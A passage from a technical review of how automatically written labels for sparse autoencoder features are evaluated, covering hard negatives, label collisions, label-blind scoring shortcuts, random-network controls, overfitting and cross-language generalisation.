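Any one set of hard negatives catches only one kind of vagueness. If a feature responds to dates in legal contracts, dated newspaper reports would show that the label "dates" is too broad, but the label "legal contracts" would still score very well. Contracts without dates are needed to catch that label. So whoever builds the test has to guess in advance how a label might be too broad, or find near misses automatically.

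In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) use text similarity to automatically find sentences close to the activating ones, and test labels against these close negatives. They observe that machine-written labels tend to be too broad and to overlook features with several meanings, and they report that the close negatives expose biases in existing methods. They also improved the labels by writing each one as a set of separate components and revising it over several rounds.

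Scores on hard negatives are harder to compare across studies, though. The accurate label in the table also lost five points, because the scorer makes more mistakes when passages are harder to tell apart, and the label would lose more if the negatives were harder still. Such a test can rank two labels for one feature on the same passages, but a score of 0.89 doesn't mean much on its own.

It would take less work to instruct the judging model to mark vague labels down. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) does this in a prompt for rating features and their explanations. The prompt includes a warning about words such as "things", "terms" and "important words", and an instruction not to reward labels that give only the topic of the whole sentence. That should catch "legal contracts". But the judge gets only passages that activate the feature. For a feature labelled "dates", these would all contain a date,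 so the judge can't detect that the label is too broad.

Generic labels that sound impressive may be the most misleading. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* reports that, in the settings it studies, SAEs can favour simple patterns that occur alongside reasoning. Suppose a feature fires on words like "therefore" and "wait". The label "step-by-step reasoning" would score well when tested on random web text, and only a passage that used those words without reasoning would show that the label is wrong.

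### Rare features

A large enough random sample would also expose a generic label, provided the researchers reported precision or F1 rather than balanced accuracy, which ignores how rare a feature is. If the contract-date feature fires on 0.1% of passages, a scorer that accepts 90% of those and 2% of all others gets a balanced accuracy of 0.94, although its precision is only about 4%. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, would be 0.08.

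Oikarinen and colleagues found that most of the failures in their tests of scoring metrics occur because the neurons rarely fire. When they doubled the size of a correct concept by adding random false positives, balanced accuracy fell noticeably (by more than 0.001) for only 54% of neurons, while F1 fell for 99.8%. If a feature fires on 1,000 passages in a million, adding 1,000 wrong passages to a perfect label lowers balanced accuracy from 1 to 0.9995 and F1 from 1 to 0.67. For neurons that fire on more than a tenth of inputs, every metric they tested except recall detected the change, but few SAE features fire nearly that often.

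The extra positives in this test are artificial, since nobody writes a label that covers contract dates plus random other passages. But Oikarinen and colleagues got almost the same results when they used real broader concepts instead.

How much the failure matters depends on which labels are being compared. A second test used neurons whose correct label is known, such as the output neurons of an image classifier, to measure how reliably each metric ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing scores about 0, ordinary correlation scored 0.88, F1 0.81, balanced accuracy 0.80 and correlation on OpenAI's mix of top and random passages 0.66. Balanced accuracy comes close to F1, probably because most of the wrong labels in this test belong to other neurons and aren't broader versions of the right one. It is reasonable for distinguishing "dates in legal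 contracts" from an unrelated label like "football positions", but poor when the alternative is a broader label like "dates".

### Labels that many features share

A label can be accurate and still fail to single out its feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, counted how often this happens in a public collection of 722 labelled features from two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The features had only 235 distinct labels, and 82% of features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" was used for 101 features.

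McCann measures the loss in bits. Picking one of $N$ features at random takes $\log_2 N$ bits to specify, and a label shared by $n_a$ features leaves $\log_2 n_a$ of them unresolved. On average a label therefore supplies

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

For this collection, that is 6.65 bits of a possible 9.5. A typical label therefore narrows 722 candidates to about seven, and choosing among those would take the missing 2.85 bits.

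Human experts wrote these labels. McCann expects machine-written labels to collide at least as often, because explainers are given fewer examples and are meant to score highly, but didn't test this. Collisions may be less common in a random sample of features, because nearly all the most common labels in this collection concern grammar, such as "plural subjects" and "promotes singular verbs", and McCann notes that many of the Gemma features come from the same conceptual region. The labels also average only three words, which may make collisions more likely.

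Some collisions aren't mistakes either. The features labelled "plural nouns" come from 18 different places in the two models. A network that passes information from layer to layer may well track plural nouns in several of them, so the label could be true of each feature. In other cases the experts knew they were leaving something out. They noted that some of the "plural nouns" features fire in algebra, some in scientific text and some in several languages.

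Detection can't notice any of this, because it never compares a feature with its neighbours. If two features fire on the same test passages and have the same label, they must get the same score. McCann proposes a discrimination score that makes the comparison directly:

$$S_{\mathrm{disc}}(f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g \in D(f)} \mathbb{E}_{(t^+,\,t^-)}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big\{J(t^+, E(f)) > J(t^-, E(f))\big\}\Big]$$

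$D(f)$ holds the $k$ features whose firing overlaps most with that of $f$. For each $g$ in $D(f)$, the test draws pairs of texts $(t^+, t^-)$, where $t^+$ activates $f$ but not $g$ and $t^-$ activates $g$ but not $f$. The judge $J$ reads the label $E(f)$ and estimates how likely $f$ is to fire on each text. The score is the share of pairs in which $t^+$ gets the higher estimate.

Suppose the contract-date feature has a neighbour that fires on the names of the parties. One text might say that a lease ends on 30 June 2021, and the other might name the landlord. The label "dates in legal contracts" should let the judge pick the first text almost every time. "Legal contracts" fits both, so the judge would have to guess and the score would be about 0.5. (It could be lower, because the formula gives no credit for ties.)

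McCann suggests eight neighbours and four pairs for each, and estimates that the test takes about 32 times as much work as a detection score. That looks too high, because the test needs 64 judgements per feature and the detection tests above already take 100. But McCann hasn't run the test on any labels, so nobody knows how well it works in practice.

McCann's simpler proposal is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that share it. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would drop to 0.009. This seems too crude to use, since an explainer could avoid the whole penalty by rewording the label as "nouns in the plural".

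### Beating the scorer without the label

All of these tests assume that the scorer gets its answers from the label. Chen checked whether the scorer needs the label by writing simple rules that use only how the test's software put each item together, without the label or the words of the passage.

The clearest case is fuzzing on Neuronpedia, where the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. A typical run has 20 activating passages and five non-activating ones. In an activating passage, the software marks each token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum. A non-activating passage has no such tokens, so the software marks random ones, using the average number of active tokens in the activating passages, rounded up. That average includes weakly active tokens, which are never marked in the activating passages, so the non-activating passages get more marks, 3.6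 on average against 1.9.

So a program can answer by counting the marks. Chen's rule answers "no" if a passage has exactly the number of marks that the software gives non-activating passages, and "yes" otherwise. Over 1,001 stored runs on 500 random GPT-2 features, this rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with an average of 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels.

| Test items | What the rule uses | Rule | Language model |
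|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia fuzzing, GPT-2 | Number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia fuzzing, GPT-2 | Whether the middle token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia fuzzing, Gemma 2 2B | Number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| OpenAI simulation, GPT-2 XL | Order of passages in the file | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The last row gives correlations, and the other rows give balanced accuracies. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five most strongly activating passages first, so predicting 1 for every token in those five and 0 elsewhere beats GPT-4's token-by-token predictions. GPT-4 wasn't given the order of the file, so it couldn't have used this cue. The current version of Delphi has a similar flaw, because it always marks the same position in a non-activating passage. A rule that checks that position scored 0.978 on items Chen built from Delphi's code.

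The counting rule has an unfair advantage because Chen gives it the number of marks on non-activating passages, which the software calculates from the real activations. A version without that number, which answers "yes" for any passage with fewer marks than the run's maximum, scored 0.905. Chen found this version after looking at the data, then tested it unchanged on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902, against 0.844 for the language models. On the 27 Gemma runs, it wasn't clearly better than the language models. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them, but the reconstruction reproduced the stored order of the items in every run.

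The evidence mostly suggests that the language models were not counting marks themselves. Chen gave each non-activating passage a set of marks copied from an activating one, which cut the counting rule's score to 0.499 but changed the score of Llama 3.1 70b, one of the two main scorers, by only 0.001. The other main scorer, Gemini 2.0 Flash, showed no sign of using the count, but it accepted activating passages 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no mark. It might have used the marks' position, or those passages might be harder to judge.

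A scorer trained on such items can achieve much of its performance without explanations. Chen trained a small model to predict which tokens activate a feature, using Neuronpedia's stored snippets, which usually have the most strongly activating token in the middle. With every explanation left blank, it reached 83% of the score of the same model trained with explanations.

### Swapping the labels

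Chen concludes that a score is evidence about an explanation $e$ only if

$$\text{score}(e) > S_{\mathcal{G}} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{score}(\tilde e) \le S_{\mathcal{G}}$$

where $S_{\mathcal{G}}$ is the best score that any label-blind rule achieves on the same items and $\tilde e$ is a shuffled explanation, one that belongs to a different feature. The 0.838 fails the first condition, even though the Llama scorer was probably reading the labels.

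To see whether any scorer could pass, Chen built cleaner items for simulation. Each of 49 GPT-2 features had about five stretches of web text that activate it, with the strongest token at a random position, and five random stretches, all 64 tokens long. Always guessing the middle token now gave a correlation of 0.003. Jev, a commercial model that chooses from set answers instead of generating text, averaged 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, and it scored higher with the real explanation for 46 of the 49 features. An open model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.194 with real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

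This is good evidence that the label's wording can matter a lot, but the correlations are modest. A predictor given each passage's true average activation, but no information about individual tokens, would score 0.166. Jev scores higher than that, but the difference is no longer significant once Chen corrects for the number of tests in the paper.

Shuffling is also a weak test of a label's content. If we replaced "legal contracts" with "pruning roses", the score for the contract-date feature would collapse. That would show that the content of "legal contracts" matters, even though it's the wrong label. A more demanding control would use the label of a neighbouring feature, such as the one for party names. If that label did about as well, we'd know that the score reflected only the general topic.

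Chen doesn't show that published rankings of features or dictionaries are wrong. Jev ranked the 49 features similarly on Neuronpedia's snippets and on the clean text, with a rank correlation of 0.73, and a preregistered test found no sign that the cues had reordered them. Chen also looked at two dictionaries for Gemma 2 9b. Paulo and colleagues had reported slightly higher fuzzing scores for the larger one (0.76 against 0.73). The counting rule does better on the smaller dictionary, so a scorer that counted marks would have narrowed the published gap.

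That doesn't prove the rankings are right. When Chen planted a cue in real data, the preregistered test missed it in all 200 trials. The cue had barely changed the ranking, so there was little to detect. We still don't know whether the test would detect a real reordering.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

Another control keeps the labels but removes what the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random parameters. Llama 3.1 70b then labeled and scored 100 features from each SAE.

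For the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random versions overlapped. In smaller models, the trained version had a clearer lead. In a further control, the researchers fed the trained model a new random vector each time a word appeared, even when the word was repeated. This control scored close to chance.

That last control helps explain the result. A random network can't do anything useful with language, but it turns the same word into similar numbers each time. An SAE can therefore find a feature that fires on the word "March", and an explainer can label it correctly. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tend to fire on one or a few distinct tokens, while features from trained networks respond to a wider range of tokens in later layers. So the labels for a random network may well be true and deserve their scores, but a high average score doesn't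 show that the SAE has found something the network learned.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network, Gemma 2 2B, and randomised part of the dictionary. In one version, they gave each feature a random starting direction and kept its cosine similarity to that direction at 0.8 or above during training. Labels for these features averaged 0.88 on a detection test, compared with 0.90 for labels of a normal SAE's features.

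This result is less damaging than it sounds because the restriction is fairly loose. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to some other direction that training moves it toward. More importantly, the encoder, the part of the SAE that determines when each feature fires, was trained as usual. A detection score measures how well the feature's firing can be predicted from its label, so a good score is not very surprising.

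When the researchers froze the encoder at random values instead, the labels did much worse, and only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. This is the more relevant baseline for labels that describe when a feature fires, and normal SAEs clearly beat it. Still, a fair number of features with essentially arbitrary firing patterns can get labels that score well. Each comparison used 200 features. The negatives were random, so generic labels may have raised the scores for every version.

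Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. They also built artificial data with known features. In the more realistic setting, three of the four SAE designs they tried recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well and still miss most of the true features, and label scores on the features it did find wouldn't reveal that others were missing.

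### Scores with no label at all

If a score depends so much on the feature, researchers could leave the label out. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) show a reader five short passages, four that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and ask for the odd one out. For the contract-date feature, four passages would have a contract date marked and the fifth would have random words marked. A reader who guesses would be right 20% of the time.

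The researchers took the test themselves on 105 features from a small model, SmolLM2, and were right 64% of the time. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores. Here too, a reader might pick out the odd passage because its marks are in strange places, without working out what the others have in common.

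Paulo and Belrose also tried a version without a language model, in which a small embedding program checks whether a feature's activating passages resemble one another more than they resemble other text. Its scores correlated at 0.87 with ordinary fuzzing scores, but only at 0.52 with detection scores.

The 0.87 correlation is striking because fuzzing is supposed to grade labels, and the embedding program doesn't use them. About three quarters of the variation in fuzzing scores between features can be predicted from how similar each feature's passages are to one another. Labels could still affect the scores, since an explainer will probably write a better label when the passages have something obvious in common. But if one feature's label scores 0.9 and another's scores 0.7, the most likely reason is that the first feature is easier to describe, and the gap is only weak evidence of which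 label is better written.

To judge a label by its score, we have to keep the feature and the passages fixed and change only the label's wording. Explanation-free scoring can't do this. It is suited to comparing dictionaries, because it removes the effects of the explainer's skill and prompt. A feature that passes still needs a label, and someone has to check that label.

### Changing the passages

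*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measured how much scores change when researchers vary one part of the procedure at a time: the collection of text, the random draw of activating passages, the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini) or the wording of the label. The table gives the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features, first for Pythia-160M and then for Apertus-8B. The share is near 1 when features keep their relative scores after the change and near 0 when they don't.

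| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Collection of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw of passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |

Simulation scores, like detection scores, hold up when explanations are reworded, and purity scores do so to a lesser extent, as we'd expect if the scorers respond to meaning. Scores are much less stable in the last row, which uses a new random draw from the same text. There, a feature's old simulation score doesn't predict its new one, and detection, the most stable scheme overall, does only a little better.

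Some instability between collections of text is legitimate, because a feature for legal dates ought to look different in computer code. But scores also shifted between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections. The labels stayed similar throughout, according to two automatic measures of text similarity. However, those measures might not detect the difference between "dates" and "dates in legal contracts", so small changes in the labels could account for some of the shift in scores.

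The figures can also be low simply because the features have similar scores. If every feature scored between 0.88 and 0.92, there would be few stable differences to find, and even slight noise would push the share towards zero. The study used one scorer, one layer per model and at most 267 features per condition. It tests whether scores are consistent, not whether they are correct.

Averages hide how unstable the scores are. The mean detection score for Pythia-160M stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across the four collections of text, but the draw of passages accounted for 59% of the variation in Pythia's simulation scores, compared with less than 7% for the type of SAE. The rankings are more worrying for anyone who wants to pick out particular features. Under simulation, detection and purity, the ten best-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as two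 random sets of ten would.

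## Whether the score holds on new examples

A label that scores well on one set of test passages may score badly on the next if scores depend heavily on which passages are drawn. A label is overfitted if it fits the examples that a model used to write or choose it but fails on new ones. The usual safeguard is to score labels on held-out examples, which the explainer did not see. This works well against some overfitted labels but not at all against others, depending on how they became overfitted.

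### Lists, strong activations and luck

The crudest overfitted label is a list. Suppose an explainer sees 20 passages that activate the contract-date feature, and its label names the particular dates in them, such as "3 March 2019" and "30 June 2021". A scorer with this label would accept all 20 passages. But if only 12 of 50 held-out activating passages contain a date on the list, and the scorer rejects every negative, the label's balanced accuracy is

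$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{12}{50} + 1\right) = 0.62$$

On the original 20 passages and the same negatives, it would have been 1.

Explainers can make the same mistake in subtler ways. In EleutherAI's example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", an explainer that happened to be given only passages with "don't" could leave "won't" out of the label. Held-out passages would reveal the omission, provided they are really new. Contracts often share standard wording, so near-copies of one lease could easily end up in both the explainer's passages and the held-out set.

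A label can also describe only a feature's strongest activations. Paulo and colleagues found this weakness in labels written from top-activating examples. They tested ten passages from each tenth of a feature's activation range, and these labels did worst on the weakest activations. If "start dates of property leases" covers all ten passages from the top tenth and four of ten from each of the others, and the scorer makes no other mistakes, the label scores 1 on the top tenth and 0.73 on the whole range.

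Testing an explanation on held-out examples doesn't show whether it holds for weaker activations if those examples also come from the feature's strongest activations. This matters because weak activations can affect a model's behaviour. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* that behaviours they wanted to explain sometimes depended on activations weaker than those their labels described.

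Finally, a label can win by luck. Many systems write several labels for each feature and keep the one with the highest score. On a test with 50 activating and 50 non-activating passages, a label that lets the scorer do no better than chance has an expected score of 0.5, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05$$

The best of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. So the best of 50 worthless labels should score about 0.61. The table gives the expected score of the best label for other numbers of labels and test passages.

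| Worthless labels tried | Best score on 100 passages | Best score on 400 passages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Luck also inflates the scores of good labels. If 50 labels all had a true score of 0.80 and their errors were independent, the highest measured score would be about 0.89. Real candidates' errors are rarely independent, though. Fifty rewordings of "dates in legal contracts" would be right and wrong on mostly the same passages, so picking the best of them would inflate the score much less.

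### How large a test has to be

There is a general limit on how far luck can move a score. For a single label and $n$ independent test passages, Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance of a gap larger than $\varepsilon$ between the measured and true scores at no more than $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. With $K$ labels, the chance that any of them has such a gap is at most $K$ times that. Setting this equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives a bound that holds for all the labels at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$:

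$$|\text{measured score} - \text{true score}| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 50 labels, 100 passages and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 0.19. A winning label with a measured score of 0.80 could have a true score as low as about 0.61. This is close to a worst case, and the gap will usually be smaller.

A fresh test set removes the bias from selection. Researchers choose the winning label on one set of passages and then score only that label on another. A worthless label that reached 0.61 by luck on the first set should fall back to 0.50 on average on the second. The new score still has random error, with a bound of 0.14 for one label on 100 passages, but the error is no more likely to raise the score than to lower it. The test set works only once, because if researchers see the result, rewrite the label and test it on the same passages again, those passages become part of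 the selection.

Longer labels need more test data because there are more of them to choose from. If each word is a choice from 10,000, there are $K = 10{,}000^L$ possible labels of $L$ words, and $\ln K$ grows by about 9.2 with each word. To keep every possible label's measured score within 0.1 of its true score, with $\delta = 0.05$, we'd need about 2,000 passages for four-word labels and about 9,400 for 20-word labels. These numbers are pessimistic because no explainer searches every string of words, but an explainer that can use more words does have more ways to fit chance patterns in its examples.

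With a fresh test set, the bound no longer depends on the label's length. However, a long label usually makes several claims, and each needs its own test passages. If the label is "dates in legal contracts, including amendments", and one activating passage in 50 comes from an amendment, a test with 50 activating passages will contain about one passage from an amendment. The label could be completely wrong about amendments and its score would barely drop.

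Extra words often add little accuracy. Boggust and colleagues wrote labels in a structured language, in which "[:symbol 54:]" replaces a long sentence about the number 54 and the events it often goes with. These labels were about as accurate as those from two ordinary labelling methods, but their median length was 41 characters, compared with 139 and 55.

### Labels that change with the text

A label can hold on thousands of new passages and still apply to only one kind of text. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gives the classic example, using a language model that Google released in 2018. In a collection of questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer were about the meaning of songs. In sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones described historical events and started with dates. In novels, they described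 people pulling out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies.

Across four collections of text, Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Two people independently looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both found one in 20 of 25 sets chosen using a neuron's activation, and in 27 of 33 sets chosen using a random direction. They agreed on a pattern in only four of 29 sets of random sentences. So the patterns were mostly real, but finding a clear one was not evidence that the neuron was special.

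Part of the explanation is that each collection occupied its own region of BERT's activation space, where similar sentences sat close together. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tended to be neighbours with something in common, and these neighbours differed between collections. Some directions did have a more general meaning. In a single collection, 23% to 30% of the neuron-word pairs tested had a steady trend, in which the word became more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. Only 1.9% had a steady trend in all four collections.

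The study used an older model and examined neurons rather than SAE features, but SAE features depend on the text too. When Paulo and colleagues switched to a collection closer to the SAE's training text, the share of features that never fired fell from 15% to 1%. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* found that a feature's score on one collection is a poor guide to its score on another.

The most controlled recent test changes the language while keeping the meaning fixed. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is useful because it is written in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a program can convert between them without loss. Karne selected features of Gemma 3 27B that fired on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose Neuronpedia labels described meaning, then checked whether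 they fired on other versions of the sentence. The table shows how often they failed to fire.

| Layer | English, reworded | Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

In layer 53, the features failed to fire on the same meaning about four times as often in Serbian as in reworded English. One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in every version except Serbian Cyrillic. A reader wouldn't expect this from the label, and a test on held-out English passages wouldn't reveal it.

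The comparison with English and Russian probably exaggerates the problem, because Karne selected features that had already fired on those languages. The comparison between the two alphabets doesn't have this bias, and its gap grows from almost nothing in layer 16 to nine percentage points in layer 53. A more serious limitation is that Karne checked only the last token of each sentence, so a feature that fired on the word for "skier" and then stopped would count as a miss. The results were also almost the same when Karne included features whose labels didn't describe meaning, which suggests that the features themselves respond less reliably to Serbian and that the labels are wrong only in omitting this.

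### Systems that search for higher scores

Overfitting is a bigger risk when a system is optimized to raise the score. Choi and colleagues at Transluce, a research lab, built an early trained explainer in 2024 and guarded against this risk by splitting their text into three equal parts. The explainer wrote labels from the first part, a scorer used the second to choose among them, and the researchers kept the third for final tests. They had GPT-4o-mini write 50 labels for each of 2,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, then trained it to produce the highest-scoring ones. The trained model wrote 25 labels per neuron, and the researchers put the best in a public database.

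Choosing the best of several candidate labels improved scores. Five candidates for one neuron scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86, and the winner correctly identified word fragments such as "ab". Luck in the selection had little effect on average, since the winning labels' simulation scores for 100 neurons were only 0.04 lower on the final test set than on the set used to choose them. But most of the published scores, including those that show steady gains from trying more labels, come from the selection set, so luck inflates them somewhat.

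Choi and colleagues also compared their labels with a human expert's on the final test set. Both sides could choose their best label on the selection set, although the expert tried only about three per neuron. The machine labels scored 0.61 and the expert's scored 0.55. Because the scorer had been trained on machine-written labels, the researchers repeated the test with a larger model that had no such training. The machine labels still scored higher, by 0.38 to 0.34, a lead about two thirds as large as before.

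Both comparisons used the same measure on the same mix of mostly strong activations, so they don't show whether the labels also improved on other measures or other mixes. Puri and colleagues' results are discouraging, because many high-scoring labels from an explainer trained on high simulation scores had low purity.

*SAEExplainer* has better evidence on this point. In its main training stage, the explainer writes several labels for a feature, and another model writes texts from each one. A label's reward is the highest activation that any of its texts produces, and the explainer learns to prefer labels with high rewards. The final tests used features that were not in the training data and included two scores other than the reward. The input score measures how well a label captures what activates the feature, and the output score measures how well it captures the feature's effects. Across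 two layers in each of three models, the trained explainer beat the best competing method in 10 of 12 comparisons on these scores, although two of the wins were by about a third of a percentage point.

The gains were smaller on measures further from the reward. In one model, the first round of reward training raised the success rate of texts written from the labels by 26%. It raised the input score by 20 percentage points and the output score by five.

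The reward also favours narrow labels, because one strongly activating text is enough to score well. For one feature, the trained explainer's label was about film titles containing the word "Hates". A model then wrote a sentence listing three such titles, and the feature fired at 12.4, about four times its highest recorded activation of 3.0. This shows that the label names something that drives the feature, but not whether the feature also fires on "hates" in a letter or a news report. Testing that would require ordinary activating passages.

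*SAEVerbalizer* describes an explainer that labels a feature from its direction, without seeing the passages that activate it. The explainer learns to produce Neuronpedia labels from up to 48,000 features whose labels passed a quality check. A language model judged that the explainer's labels for unseen features agreed with Neuronpedia's in 52% to 81% of cases, depending on how the researchers chose the features. Without training, the explainer's labels agreed in 1% to 3% of cases. On a new dictionary for the same layer, the trained explainer's agreement was 57% to 66%.

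That is good evidence that the skill carries over to new features, but the training was meant to increase agreement with Neuronpedia, and the researchers didn't measure whether the new labels predict activations. If Neuronpedia had wrongly labelled the contract-date feature "start dates of property leases", an explainer that repeated this would count as correct. An accurate label could also count as wrong because it differs from Neuronpedia's. For one feature, Neuronpedia's label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the trained explainer's was "forever", the token that activated the feature most strongly in every example.

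Agents revise labels for individual features instead of training an explainer. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes an agent that uses activations as feedback to make descriptions more precise. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) reports more detailed results for a system called InterpAgent. The system starts with an ordinary label, tests it on prompts that should or shouldn't activate the feature, and revises it up to four times. It then ranks the original and revised labels on seven measures, including detection and fuzzing.

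With Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, one of the four revised labels ranked first for about 80% of features. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando regard this as a consistent improvement, but a revised label would also rank first 80% of the time if the original and all four revisions were equally good.

| Explainer and layer | Features | Original label wins | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 | Revision 4 |
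|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, 17 | 60 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 17 | 200 | 20.5% | 24.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 13 | 100 | 21.0% | 27.0% | 18.0% | 21.0% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, 17 | 100 | 34.0% | 6.0% | 18.0% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, 13 | 1,500 | 39.1% | 9.1% | 17.6% | 16.2% | 18.1% |

The results for Claude and Gemini are close to the 20% per label we'd expect by chance. With GPT-4o mini, the original label won more often than any single revision. Revision may still help some features, but these win rates don't show it. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando used the same seven measures to choose the winners and to judge the method, with no separate final test.

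The measures are also noisy, since detection used only five passages of each kind. For a feature that responds to informal French, the third and fourth revisions of the label had nearly the same wording, about colloquial French in discussions of technology. One scored 1.39 on how much more strongly the feature fires on prompts that should activate it, which is a large effect in the right direction. The other scored −0.72, an effect in the wrong direction. Because the labels mean nearly the same thing, such a large difference is much more likely to come from the prompts.

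The clearest evidence outside the ranking comes from an intervention on a feature that InterpAgent labelled as Spanish language and culture. Amplifying the feature made the model switch into Spanish and recommend Spain for a holiday. This supports the label, but it is a single chosen example and doesn't show that revision improved the label.

### Inputs unlike the test pool

Even a perfect split into training and test passages has a limit, because both come from the same pool. Suppose a share $q$ of the inputs that a model meets in use are unlike anything in that pool. If a label's predictions are right at rate $a$ on familiar inputs and $b$ on unfamiliar ones, the overall rate is

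$$(1-q)\,a + q\,b$$

A larger test gives a better estimate of $a$ but no information about $b$. If $a$ is 0.95 and one input in ten is unfamiliar, the overall rate could be anywhere from about 0.86 to 0.96. The overall rate is also misleading if the unfamiliar inputs are the important ones, such as an attack nobody has tried before.

Some features carry over to inputs very different from the SAE's training data. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet only on activations from text, but its features also responded sensibly to images. One feature fired both on discussions of security vulnerabilities and on code that contained them. Templeton and colleagues hope that an SAE trained on abstract discussions of a danger might therefore detect concrete cases of it, but they call these observations very preliminary.

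The Serbian results are a reason not to rely on that hope, since changing only the alphabet made some features fail. Researchers can add more languages, formats and deliberately strange inputs to the pool, but they can't sample cases they haven't thought of. For those cases, they need another reason to expect a label to hold, such as causal evidence, which Paulo and colleagues note may be more robust than correlations when the inputs change.

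## Whether knowing when a feature fires tells you what it does

Causal evidence comes from changing a feature and seeing what happens to the output. Labels written from activating passages often predict the result poorly. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives the example of an SAE feature in Gemma 2 that fires on the word "primary". Amplifying the feature moderately has no clear effect, and amplifying it strongly makes the model repeat "school" rather than "primary", as if it were continuing from "primary".

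In an SAE, separate weights govern what activates a feature and what the feature changes. The encoder determines when the feature fires. Steering adds the feature's decoder direction to the activations, and later layers determine how that affects the output. The label "the word 'primary'" correctly describes what activates its feature, but it is wrong if read as a prediction of what the model will write. A reader who knows English could still have guessed "school", because a feature that marks the current word as "primary" should promote whatever usually comes next. So a label for what activates a feature can help predict its effects, but only with some extra reasoning.

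*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on sentences about business and competition, but promotes the concept of war when amplified. Someone who knew only when it fires would miss the connection to war, and someone who knew only its effect might think it concerned military conflict. Together, the two findings suggest that the feature helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

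### Neuron labels as causal claims

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's neuron labels predict when a neuron fires and whether they describe what it does. They randomly sampled 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8 on OpenAI's simulation test, about 1,700 by their count.

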